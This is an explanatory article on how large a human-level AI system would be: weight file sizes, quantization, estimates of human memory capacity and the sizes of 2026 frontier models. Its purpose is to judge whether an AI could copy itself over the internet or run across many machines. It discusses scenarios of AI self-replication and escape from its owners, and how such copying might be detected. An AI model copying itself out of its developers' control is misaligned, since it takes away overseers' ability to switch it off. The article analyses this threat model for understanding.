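# How Large Is a Human-Level AI System? Storage, Copying over the Internet, and the Relation of Model Size to Capability

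## The claim that human-level software would be too large, and what "size" means

Human-level artificial intelligence is software that can do the intellectual work of a competent person in most fields. Researchers and writers have argued for decades about whether it would fit on one hard drive, whether anyone (including the software itself) could copy it over the internet, and whether it could run across many ordinary computers. Its size matters mostly because it affects who can control the system. If the system can run only in a few large buildings full of specialised chips, the owners of those buildings can switch it off, but they may not be able to if it fits on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

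*14.1 Would we know if AGI is already born?*, a 2026 Substack essay by Jaanus, reports that most engineers think it impossible for an AI to leave the data centre because of its size. On this view, a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, has trillions of parameters (the numbers set by training) and fills several terabytes (thousands of gigabytes). Downloading it over a home connection of 200 megabits per second would take about three days. Running it across many machines would be worse, because each machine would keep waiting for data from the others, and a sentence that takes a second in a server room would take hours. Jaanus disagrees, partly because engineers can shrink models, by up to a hundredfold on one calculation the essay cites. The essay also takes "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a conscious machine, but the size argument does not depend on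 consciousness.

In Live Science's 2026 article *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, says that replicating a full language model is "not like copying a small worm across a network". A worm is a malicious program that spreads by copying itself. Watkins thinks the resources required currently rule out replicating a system as powerful as Anthropic's model Mythos. An undated forum post, *AI Is Not a Threat*, argues that a general AI built for specialised chips, such as those used by Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo, could not escape to a consumer PC.

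The opposite prediction is at least thirty years old. In 1995 Robert Epstein, founder of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, told Charles Platt of *Wired* that the creators of a true AI would clone it for safekeeping, and that someone would sooner or later get one of the clones and alter it slightly. He said it would be "trivially easy" for such an entity to multiply itself a millionfold with ten times the bandwidth of the network of the day. He expected it to be "a big, smart entity", according to Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, which includes passages from the interview. So Epstein too assumed a large program. His condition about bandwidth suggests that he saw the 1995 network as something of an obstacle, but he expected networks to become fast enough. The argument continued with a 2001 debate over whether an AI could run across the internet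 at all.

### The argument in numbered form

None of these writers lays the case out step by step. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. Human-level ability needs a very large amount of stored information.
2. That amount exceeds what one drive can hold.
3. Ordinary machines could not run software of that size, at least not at a useful speed.
4. Nobody could make the software much smaller and keep the ability.
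5. Therefore nobody, the software included, could copy it over the internet or run it across the internet.

Premise 1 could mean that the most capable models built so far are very large, or that no program below a certain size could reach human level. Jaanus and Watkins offer evidence only for the first claim. *Sizes of superintelligence*, a post on an AI safety forum, makes the second. It sorts superintelligence into levels, starting just above human, and holds that each level requires a minimum size of code, memory and energy consumption. If there is such a minimum and it is large, premise 4 follows, since no method of compression could get below it. If premise 1 only describes today's models, the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4, which needs its own evidence.

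Even the strong reading does not settle whether an AI could escape. According to *Sizes of superintelligence*, an AI might get out onto the internet but would then probably be short of computing resources, which would limit what it could work out.

The claim about size is often made alongside a separate argument that someone would detect the copying. Live Science reports that hundreds of gigabytes moving through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, and Jaanus points out that owners would notice their phones and computers growing hot and slow. These points would apply even to a file that fits comfortably on one drive, so they do not support premises 1 to 4.

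### What a model consists of

The most capable AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks, which perform a long calculation in layers. The network first turns its input into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own grid of numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and passes the output to the next layer. The numbers in the grids are called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the outputs come close to what the trainers want, so what the network learns is stored in their values. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that some developers publish the weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. These are called open-weight models. Users of a closed model can only send requests to the developer's computers.

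A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model might split "nicholas" into "nich", "o" and "las" (Carlini 2023, *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2*). The model predicts the next token from the tokens so far, adds it to the text, and repeats this to produce an answer of any length.

Karpathy (2023), in *Intro to Large Language Models*, a talk for a general audience, describes the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, as just two files. One holds the parameters and takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). The other is the program that runs them, about 500 lines of C code. Karpathy compares training to lossy compression, the kind used to shrink photographs. Training turned about 10 terabytes of internet text into a parameter file about seventy times smaller, which holds patterns and imperfectly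 retained facts rather than the text itself.

### Four quantities that all go by the name of size

The size of that 70-billion-parameter model can be measured in at least four ways. Its code is 500 lines long, its weights file is 140 GB, running it takes about 170 GB of working memory, and producing one token takes roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations. These measures can vary independently, so an argument that starts with one and ends with another contains an error.

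**Length of the code.** The claim that human-level software must be big is about the weights, because the code can be short. Carlini's program runs GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in about 3,000 bytes of C, including 600 for the network's architecture and 700 for the basic matrix arithmetic. (A byte is eight bits, roughly one typed character.) Carlini writes that this includes everything essential "except for the actual model weights". The same code runs the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, which share one design and differ only in the dimensions of their grids, so within that family the length of the code doesn't affect the model's capability. The code for learning can also be short. *Lessons From Microgpt* (mukhal, 2026) discusses a script by Karpathy that both trains and runs a small model in about 200 lines of Python, with the comment "Everything else is just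 efficiency." Efficiency takes a lot of code in practice, and premise 3 is largely about efficiency. But even at a generous 100 bytes a line, Karpathy's 500 lines of C take up only 50 kilobytes, and the weights file that goes with them is nearly three million times as large.

**Size of the weights file.** This follows from two numbers, how many parameters there are and how many bits each one occupies:

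bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes 70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB. At 4 bits each, the same model takes 70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB. Willison (2023) listed the 16-bit conversion among the useful points in Karpathy's talk.

The number of bits determines how precisely the file can record each value. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so converting a model from 16 bits to 4, a form of quantization, rounds every parameter to a much coarser scale. In the table of formats in indepth.dev's *GPU memory, precision, and multi-GPU inference*, a 70-billion-parameter model takes 280 GB at 32 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, with the same number of parameters. Actual file sizes differ slightly from the formula. Documentation from CoreWeave, a company that rents out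 AI hardware, says that formats below 8 bits also store scaling factors, which add about 5 percent. Willison (2026) listed the open-weight model GLM-5 at 744 billion parameters and 1.51 terabytes, while the formula gives 1.49 terabytes at 16 bits.

The download that Jaanus describes, three days at 200 megabits per second, would transfer about 6.5 terabytes, enough for a model of about 3.2 trillion parameters at 16 bits each. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model would take up 1.6 terabytes and download in 18 hours.

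Running a model takes working memory as well as storage. A drive keeps data when the power is off, but it is slow to read, so to calculate at a normal speed a computer first loads the weights into its much faster memory. It also needs room there for intermediate results. The largest of these is usually the key-value cache, which stores what the model has already computed about the earlier tokens in a text so that it doesn't have to repeat that work for each new token. A sizing guide from the computer maker Lenovo allows 20 percent on top of the weights, which brings the total for a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits from 140 GB to 168 GB.

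That is a rule of thumb, and a model can need far more or far less memory than the size of its file. The largest GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 6 GB at the 32 bits per parameter that Carlini's program reads, yet Carlini warns that running it on long texts can require around 100 GB of memory. In *The WASTE inference engine*, Bambini reports running the open-weight model Kimi K3, which has 2.78 trillion parameters, on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. The converted file took up 982 GB, but the program left most of it on the drive and fetched pieces as needed. It took 49 seconds to answer that the capital of Italy is Rome. A later version, renamed *WARP*, generates about 0.6 tokens a second, which is roughly twice as fast but still far too slow for most purposes.

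**Computation per token.** In the simplest kind of network, every parameter is used to produce every token, with about one multiplication and one addition each. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore does about 140 billion operations per token. Many of the largest models do less by using a mixture of experts, a design that splits each layer into many sub-networks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each layer and uses a small fraction of them for any one token, according to *Waste engine*, a post about Bambini's program on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Such a model has two parameter counts. The total count includes every parameter that must be stored, since the next token may need different experts, and the active count includes only those used to compute one token. Willison (2026) reports that Kimi K2.5, an earlier model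 in the same series, has 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. Stored in the same format, it would take up about fourteen times as much space as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 but do less than half as much arithmetic per token.

### Storing, running, copying and distributing

Storing a system means keeping its weights file somewhere, so only the file's size matters. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are all about this size. Premise 2 is the easiest to test, since it compares two published numbers, but the conclusion depends on it least, because a file too big for one drive can be split across two.

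Premise 3 is about running the system, which depends on working memory and computation per token. The laptop that ran Kimi K3 shows why the premise has to specify a useful speed. Given enough storage and time, a general-purpose computer can do the same arithmetic as a data centre. The specialised chips in *AI Is Not a Threat* speed up that arithmetic but are not required for it.

Copying a system means sending its file to another machine and storing it there. The transfer time is the file size divided by the connection speed. None of premises 1 to 4 is about connection speed, so the first half of the conclusion does not follow without an added premise about bandwidth. Jaanus supplies one with the three-day download, but a download that takes three days is still feasible. To do anything, the copy must also run once it arrives, so premise 3 also applies to the receiving machine.

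Distributing a system means splitting it over several machines while it runs, so that none holds all of it. Premise 3 is only about single ordinary machines, and a thousand of them together may have ample memory. The second half of the conclusion therefore also needs the claim that the machines would spend too long waiting for one another. That depends on latency, the delay before a message from one machine reaches the next, and it would be true even of a fairly small model if each token required enough messages. Epstein's forecasts concern whole copies. He imagined AIs in contact around the clock, forming what Elon University's database records as "a world mind", but each would have its own full set of stored information and a machine able to run it. A million such copies need a million times the storage of one, whereas splitting one system into a million pieces adds little storage but requires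 sending data between the pieces for every token.

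## How much information a human mind holds

The human brain is the one system that everybody agrees is human-level, so it is the obvious test of premise 1, the claim that human-level ability needs a very large amount of stored information. Researchers who start from behaviour work out how much information a person must have retained to know what people know, and their estimates mostly lie between 0.1 gigabytes and a few gigabytes. Researchers who start from anatomy multiply the number of connections between nerve cells by the amount of information each could store, and their estimates run from about 50,000 to 100,000 gigabytes.

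### Estimates from behaviour

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if playing it well took more than a billion bits, or 125 megabytes (MB). He knew of estimates for the whole brain from 10^10 to 10^15 bits and favoured the low end. He thought that people use only a very small fraction of that for the higher kinds of thinking. He did not explain how he arrived at a billion bits. The game is also easier than doing most of the work that people do, which is the test that matters here, since Turing's forecast concerned only five minutes of questioning.

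In a 1968 book, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, estimated how much a person knows by imagining someone classifying all their knowledge (reprinted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). The categories multiply quickly at first, but he thought that nobody could find even ten areas with more than ten thousand items in each, or a hundred things about which they know a thousand things. Either product is 100,000. He concluded that a machine would need about 100,000 "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He invited unconvinced readers to multiply these figures by ten.

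In the 1970s the astronomer Carl Sagan attributed a much smaller number to Minsky, quoting him as saying that a million bits might be enough for a "true intellect". Minsky told Freitas and Merkle that he did not recall making exactly that claim and believed the quotation came from the 1968 passage. That passage is about a million elements, and Minsky later put each element at a few hundred bits, so Sagan's figure is too small by a factor of hundreds.

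Minsky's later estimate was higher. Two projects that collect common-sense facts for computers, CYC and OpenMind Commonsense, had about a million entries each, and he suspected that either would have to grow at least tenfold to match a not very well-informed person. He therefore estimated that a person has 10 to 100 million "knowledge units", which he converted to a few hundred megabytes, and wrote that a mind "might fit nicely onto a present day 700 MB CD-ROM". At 300 bits a unit, 10 million units take up 375 MB and fit on one disc, but 100 million take up 3.75 GB and need six. The weakest part of the estimate is the unit. Minsky wrote "whatever these are" after "knowledge units", and a count of things a person can list leaves out skills they can't describe.

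Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, relied on experiments instead of introspection. He treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and estimated its capacity by comparing what goes in with what comes out. As Merkle (1988) describes in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer pooled his own and other people's experiments, in which subjects read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later the experimenters tested them, often with true/false or multiple-choice questions, which detect even a vague memory. They often gave the same test to people who had never encountered the material. Those scores show how much people could guess, so the difference between the groups measures what the subjects had retained. Landauer divided that amount by the time subjects had spent on the material and got very nearly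 two bits per second, whether the material was verbal, visual or musical.

Two bits a second for sixteen hours a day over seventy years comes to about 3 billion bits, or 370 MB. Landauer's several estimates, which accounted for forgetting and for how much information people need for tasks that depend on memory, came to around a billion bits. Merkle thinks the figure is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. The doubtful step is extrapolating from the laboratory to a whole life, because the experiments covered material that somebody could write a test about. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure the rate at which people learn to ride a bicycle. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) responded to Landauer in the journal *Cognitive Science*, and Landauer (1988) titled his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. His billion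 bits are therefore an estimate of what people retain, and a brain might have room for far more.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, derive an upper limit differently, from measurements of how fast people take in or act on information. They surveyed almost a century of these measurements and found that most were near 10 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, types two words, or ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of new information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards needed 12.74 seconds for a deck. Since 52 cards have about 2^226 possible orders, the champion memorised about 226 bits, at 18 bits per second. Other rates in the survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 50 for recognising objects.

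The rate counts only distinctions that matter to the task. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but the force of the keystroke does not (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026).

If nothing enters memory faster than this, a lifetime's learning has a limit. A person who took in 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 GB. Zheng and Meister add a little under 1 GB for what the genome could contribute, for a total of about 5 GB, which fits on a key-chain drive. They describe the 4 GB as learning at the pace of a card champion, but the champion's 18 bits per second would give 7 GB. A rate of 50 bits per second would give 20 GB, which would also fit on the drive.

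The argument's weakest assumption is that everything lasting comes in through this slow channel. The senses deliver about a billion bits per second. If one millionth of that left a permanent trace without the person noticing, the total would be a hundred times larger, about 400 GB. Zheng and Meister reply that nobody has convincingly proposed how this could happen, and they estimate the information gained in one known case. Experimenters raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the wiring of the kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised to match. The stripes cut the range of orientations the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, so even a brain that learned this perfectly would have gained only log2(180/40), about 2 bits. This reply is fair for broad statistics of that kind, but less convincing for the look of thousands of particular faces and objects, which no single statistic could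 summarise.

### Estimates from anatomy

Neuroscientists generally think that the brain stores memories mostly in its synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another, and that learning changes how strong they are. Anatomical estimates multiply the number of synapses, usually put at about 100 trillion (10^14), by the number of bits each can hold. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) assumed that a synapse can hold about one byte, which gives 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes (TB). He reached the same figure a second way. He had estimated from the retina that imitating a brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. However, the two figures agree only if his assumption of one byte per synapse is about right.

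Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured how precisely the brain sets the strength of a synapse. They used electron-microscope images to reconstruct a block of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. The block was about six thousandths of a millimetre across and contained 449 synapses. Most such synapses sit on a small bulge of the receiving cell, called a spine, whose size correlates with the strength of the synapse. In a few places, the same incoming fibre touched the same branch of the receiving cell twice. Those two synapses had shared the same history of signals, so any difference in size between their spines shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength.

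The spines in each pair were nearly identical in size, typically varying by about 8 percent, while spines in general varied by a factor of 60. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range fits at least 26 distinct strengths if an observer must be able to tell neighbouring strengths apart 69 percent of the time. A synapse with 26 possible strengths can store log2(26), or 4.7 bits. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses can store 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or 59 TB. Zheng and Meister round to 5 bits per synapse and give the total as "50 Terabytes", though 5 bits per synapse works out to 62.5 TB.

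The measurement comes from 17 pairs in three animals, and the multiplication applies it to every synapse in a human brain. The small sample and the extrapolation matter little compared with a gap of several orders of magnitude. A more serious problem is that the product counts every combination of synaptic strengths as a possible memory. Most combinations would not make a working brain, so Zheng and Meister call their own figure a vast overestimate.

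| Estimate | What it counts | Bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Storage for playing the imitation game | 10^9 | 0.125 |
| Minsky, 1968 | A million elements, at 300 bits each | 3 × 10^8 | 0.04 |
| Minsky, later | 10 to 100 million units, at 300 bits each | 3 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^10 | 0.4 to 4 |
| Landauer | What an adult remembers | about 10^9 | about 0.1 |
| Zheng and Meister | A hundred years at 10 bits per second | 3 × 10^10 | 4 |
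| Bartol and colleagues, times 10^14 synapses | Distinguishable synaptic strengths | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59,000 |
| Moravec | One byte per synapse | 8 × 10^14 | 100,000 |

Merkle mentions a still larger estimate, 10^20 bits, from the mathematician John von Neumann. The figure includes every nerve impulse in a lifetime, so it measures the signals passing through the brain rather than the information stored in it.

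### Why the two families differ

The anatomical figure from Bartol's measurement is about 15,000 times Zheng and Meister's lifetime limit and nearly 500,000 times Landauer's estimate. Most of the gap arises because memory tests measure content, while counting synaptic states measures raw capacity, which, like a hard drive's, doesn't depend on how much is stored.

A brain may also be unable to fill its raw capacity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* notes that only an ideal observer who could read every synapse directly would get the full log2(number of states) bits from each one. A real network has to store memories by biological means and recover them from the firing of its cells without confusing one with another, so its capacity depends on how it stores and retrieves them. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because their brains have much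 more capacity than the stored information takes up.

Redundancy widens the gap further. The visual cortex has a separate piece of tissue for each small patch of the field of view, and each piece seems to need its own synapses for tasks such as detecting edges, even though the task is the same everywhere. An engineer would store one edge detector and apply it at every point. Zheng and Meister point out that the brain has few spare neurons, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can blind a person in one part of the visual field. The information can still be redundant, because the stroke destroys the only cells serving that patch, but the neighbouring patches still hold what those cells had learned about edges.

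Behavioural tests also miss skills such as balance, pronunciation or recognising a friend's walk, so the low estimates are too low. But skills alone would account for the gap between the low and high estimates only if they took up thousands of times as much storage as everything a person could ever be tested on.

### Byrnes's estimate and the objections to it

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023) tries to estimate how much incompressible information a brain has learned, including skills. Incompressible information is what would remain after removing every repetition and regularity. His argument uses a language model as an intermediate step.

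1. GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Byrnes guesses that engineers could compress it to 100 GB with little loss.
2. He guesses that it still holds about 100 times as much as any person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on. A person's share of that kind of knowledge is then about 1 GB.
3. Brain scans and studies of brain damage suggest to him that at least a tenth or so of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores knowledge of this kind.
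4. If the rest of the cortex is equally dense, the whole holds about 10 GB, or roughly 100 billion bits.

That is a thousandth of a bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes finds this believable because synapses calculate as well as store information. If the brain uses one fact in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses for that fact. As for skills, he points out that existing models are at least decent at recognising speech, analysing images and controlling robots, and he believes that each would compress to less than a gigabyte. He asks what the hundreds or thousands of gigabytes in a larger estimate would contain.

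The second step is the doubtful one because nobody has measured how much more GPT-3 knows than a person. A commenter on Byrnes's post objects that this step nearly assumes the conclusion, because it takes for granted that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language ability requires. The capacity needed for that ability is the hardest part of the question. The AI researcher Jacob Cannell also found the factor of 100 implausible, because people are more capable than the model. Byrnes replies that people are better mainly at working out how to do new things, which he attributes to how they learn rather than how much they have stored.

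In June 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 GB to 100 GB, about a hundredth of a bit per synapse, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes put that much compressed text at perhaps 3 GB, possibly much more. Peek's case is also hard to reconcile with Zheng and Meister's survey, because storing 3 GB over fifty years means learning about 15 bits every second, day and night. Either some people learn faster than the survey suggests, or the text compresses further than Byrnes assumed, or the stories about Peek are exaggerated.

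Another objection is that even if the brain's content is small, a working system need not be. Cannell argued that compact storage requires more computation. One commenter gives the example of a three-dimensional scene. A neural network can store the scene very compactly but has to use all its parameters to work out a single point, whereas with a large index of the scene, a program can find the point in a few steps. On this view, the brain uses extra synapses to reduce computation, and a program that squeezed the same knowledge into 10 GB would need more computation. Byrnes doubts this. By his rough count, the language areas of the cortex perform about ten times as many operations per thought as GPT-3 does, the opposite of what one would expect if the extra synapses reduced computation. The dispute remains open, but it concerns how fast the system would run, which is premise 3. The commenter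 who gave the scene example agrees that the brain's true information content is probably far below 100 TB.

A system that can learn may need more storage than its current knowledge takes up. Byrnes's second correction was that he had been careless about the difference between useful information and the capacity to store it. He now suggests that the cortex keeps track of an enormous number of hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one of them. A system that had finished learning could discard the unsupported hypotheses, but one that goes on learning would have to keep some of them. If he is right, the smallest program that can do a person's job may be much smaller than the smallest one that could also learn a new job.

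### From one brain to a program

The brain's capacity can set an upper limit on the storage that human-level ability requires, but not a lower one. The brain has a raw capacity of about 60 to 100 TB, so that much is enough for at least one kind of physical system. This is sixty to a hundred times the size of the Kimi K3 file that ran, very slowly, from a laptop's drive. Software might need far less, since the behavioural estimates suggest that most of the brain's capacity holds no distinct information. The brain's capacity is therefore no evidence for the strong reading of premise 1, that no program below some large size could reach human level.

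The low estimates describe what one person has learned, but human-level software as defined here would be competent in most fields, which nobody is. The difference in size may be smaller than it sounds. If mastering a field takes 10,000 hours of study, then at Landauer's two bits per second each field takes 72 million bits, or 9 MB. A thousand fields with no overlap would take 9 GB, or 45 GB at 10 bits per second. The same caveat about skills applies to these figures, and they leave out the machinery that puts the knowledge to use.

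This also doesn't mean that engineers know how to build such a compact system. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 GB at 4 bits each, several times what Zheng and Meister allow for an entire human life, yet it is well short of human level. The reason must lie at least partly in how training fills that space and how the network uses what is stored there.

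## How large today's frontier models are on disk

Premise 2 is that the stored information in human-level software would exceed what one drive can hold. No software is yet universally accepted as human-level, so the closest available test is to compare the most capable models of 2026 with the drives on sale. The file sizes of open-weight models are public. The largest, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 terabytes and fits on a 2-terabyte laptop drive. The makers of the leading closed models don't publish their sizes, so outsiders have to estimate them.

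### The largest open-weight models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights ten days later. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on the internal design of language models, describes it as the largest open-weight release up to then, with 2.8 trillion parameters in total and 104 billion active.

The big releases that followed were no larger. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). It is K3 with further training and has the same parameter counts, according to IThome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The French company Mistral had released the 1-trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 a week earlier (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo,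 which has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

The table below includes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives the parameter count of V4 Pro as 1.6 trillion, and the Tom's Hardware article *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* gives the counts for the smaller V4.1 Flash. An asterisk marks a size calculated from the parameter count, at 4.25 or 16 bits per parameter.

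| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | File at about 4 bits | File at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.56 TB | 5.6 TB* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1.5 TB* | 5.6 TB* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | – | 0.85 TB* | 3.2 TB* |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 0.63 TB | 2.22 TB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | – | 0.53 TB* | 2.0 TB* |
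| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 0.29 TB* | 1.1 TB* |

ifeng's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that DeepSeek is training a model with 2 trillion parameters and plans to reach 8 trillion later. At 16 bits per parameter, 8 trillion parameters would take up 16 TB.

### Why Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes

Amazon offers Ergo in three number formats, which take up 2.22 TB at 16 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 626 GB at 4 bits, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The number format also affects the size of Moonshot's models. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, recorded a size of about 959 GB for the repository of Kimi K2, which had 1 trillion parameters. That is roughly 8 bits per parameter. K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters but takes up only 1.6 times as much space, because Moonshot stored most of them in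 about half as many bits.

The format, called MXFP4, stores each parameter in 4 bits and divides the parameters into groups of 32. Each group shares an 8-bit scaling factor, which the program multiplies by each of the 32 parameters when it reads them. This lets groups of very small parameters and groups of large ones both make full use of the 16 values that 4 bits allow. The scaling factor adds 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25 bits per parameter, for a total of 4.25.

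Applied to all of K3, using Bambini's more exact count of 2.78 trillion parameters, the format would give

2.78 trillion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = 1.48 TB,

which is 80 GB less than the file that Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found on Hugging Face. The difference arises because Moonshot did not convert everything. Documentation on Hugging Face for a miniature test version of K3 says that only the routed experts, those the model chooses among for each token, are in MXFP4.

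The model card, the developer's data sheet reproduced on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, gives enough dimensions to check this. K3 has 92 layers with 896 routed experts each. Each expert has three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. Together the experts have 92 × 896 × 33 million, or 2.72 trillion, parameters, which take up 1.45 TB at 4.25 bits per parameter. The rest of the network has about 57 billion parameters, which take up 0.11 TB at 16 bits each and bring the total to the observed 1.56 TB. The active count can be checked the same way. Sixteen experts in each of 92 layers have 49 billion parameters, and adding the other 57 billion gives 106 billion, close to the 104 billion on the card.

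The right size for testing premise 2 is the 4-bit file's 1.56 TB, not the 5.6 TB that IThome calculates K3.1 Pro would need at 16 bits. K3's published test scores come from the 4-bit file. The model card on Hugging Face says that Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights starting at the stage where the model learns from example answers, so the parameters adjusted to the lower precision.

### Closed models: rumours, prices and speeds

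OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the parameter counts of their leading models. TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article from August 2026, repeats a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-6 has 10 trillion parameters and gives an estimate of 8 trillion for Mythos 5. It also wrongly attributes Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to OpenAI, which is a reason not to rely on either number. Statements by rivals are only slightly more reliable. In April 2026 Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, spoke publicly about the sizes of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and Grok, but he was in a position to know only Grok's.

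Price and speed are better evidence because both depend on the number of active parameters. A chip has to read all of them from memory to produce a token, so a model with more active parameters runs more slowly on the same hardware and costs more to serve. Someone who knows the hardware can estimate that number from the speed. But outsiders usually don't know the hardware or how many users' requests the developer processes together, and Li puts the resulting uncertainty at more than a factor of two.

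Such an estimate could be far off. According to ABC Money, Ergo produces about 400 tokens a second on Amazon's standard AI chip and about 2,200 when Amazon adds a second chip designed for generating text. The weights are the same in both cases, so anyone who saw the higher speed and assumed the standard chip would underestimate the model's size by a factor of about 5.5.

It is also hard to estimate a closed model's file size from its price and speed, because these mostly reflect active parameters, while the file contains all parameters, active or not. Ergo has 20 times as many total parameters as active ones, Kimi K3 has 27 times as many, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has about 35 times as many. Even someone who knew a closed model's exact active parameter count would have to guess the ratio of total to active parameters.

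### Estimating size from what a model knows

Li's method estimates a model's total parameter count. It works because some facts can't be derived from others. A model can calculate the product of two numbers, but it can reliably give the founding year of an obscure museum only if that year is stored in its parameters. Other researchers have found that models store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that can reliably give many such facts cannot be very small.

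Li put together 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to facts that hardly any model has retained. Many ask for the founding year of an institution or the location of a place. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's research area plus one paper, system, employer or co-author, so a plausible guess at the area earns only half a point. Li used six reference models of increasing size to set the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if a model with 235 billion parameters answers it and one with 32 billion doesn't. Li later removed 89 questions, most of them because the name fitted more than one person or thing, which left 1,311.

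The next step was to give the questions to 93 open-weight models whose sizes are known, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. Their scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count:

score = 15.9 × log10(parameters) + a constant,

with the score in percentage points. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about 16 points. To estimate a closed model's size, Li asks it the same questions and reads off the parameter count at which the line reaches its score. For mixture-of-experts models, the scores follow total parameters much more closely than active ones, as one would expect if the facts are spread over all the experts.

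Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from the others. The typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 86 percent were within a factor of 3. Some were much worse, such as 490 billion parameters for a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li therefore gives each closed model a range that extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction and should contain the true size nine times out of ten.

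The table gives some of these estimates. The last two columns convert them to file sizes, the first for the central estimate stored in K3's format and the second for the worst case, the top of the band stored at 16 bits.

| Model | Estimated parameters | 90% band | File at 4.25 bits, central estimate | File at 16 bits, top of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | 2.5 TB | 30 TB |
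| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | 1.9 TB | 22 TB |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.0 trillion | 0.94 to 9.6 trillion | 1.6 TB | 19 TB |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | 2.0 trillion | 0.62 to 6.3 trillion | 1.1 TB | 13 TB |
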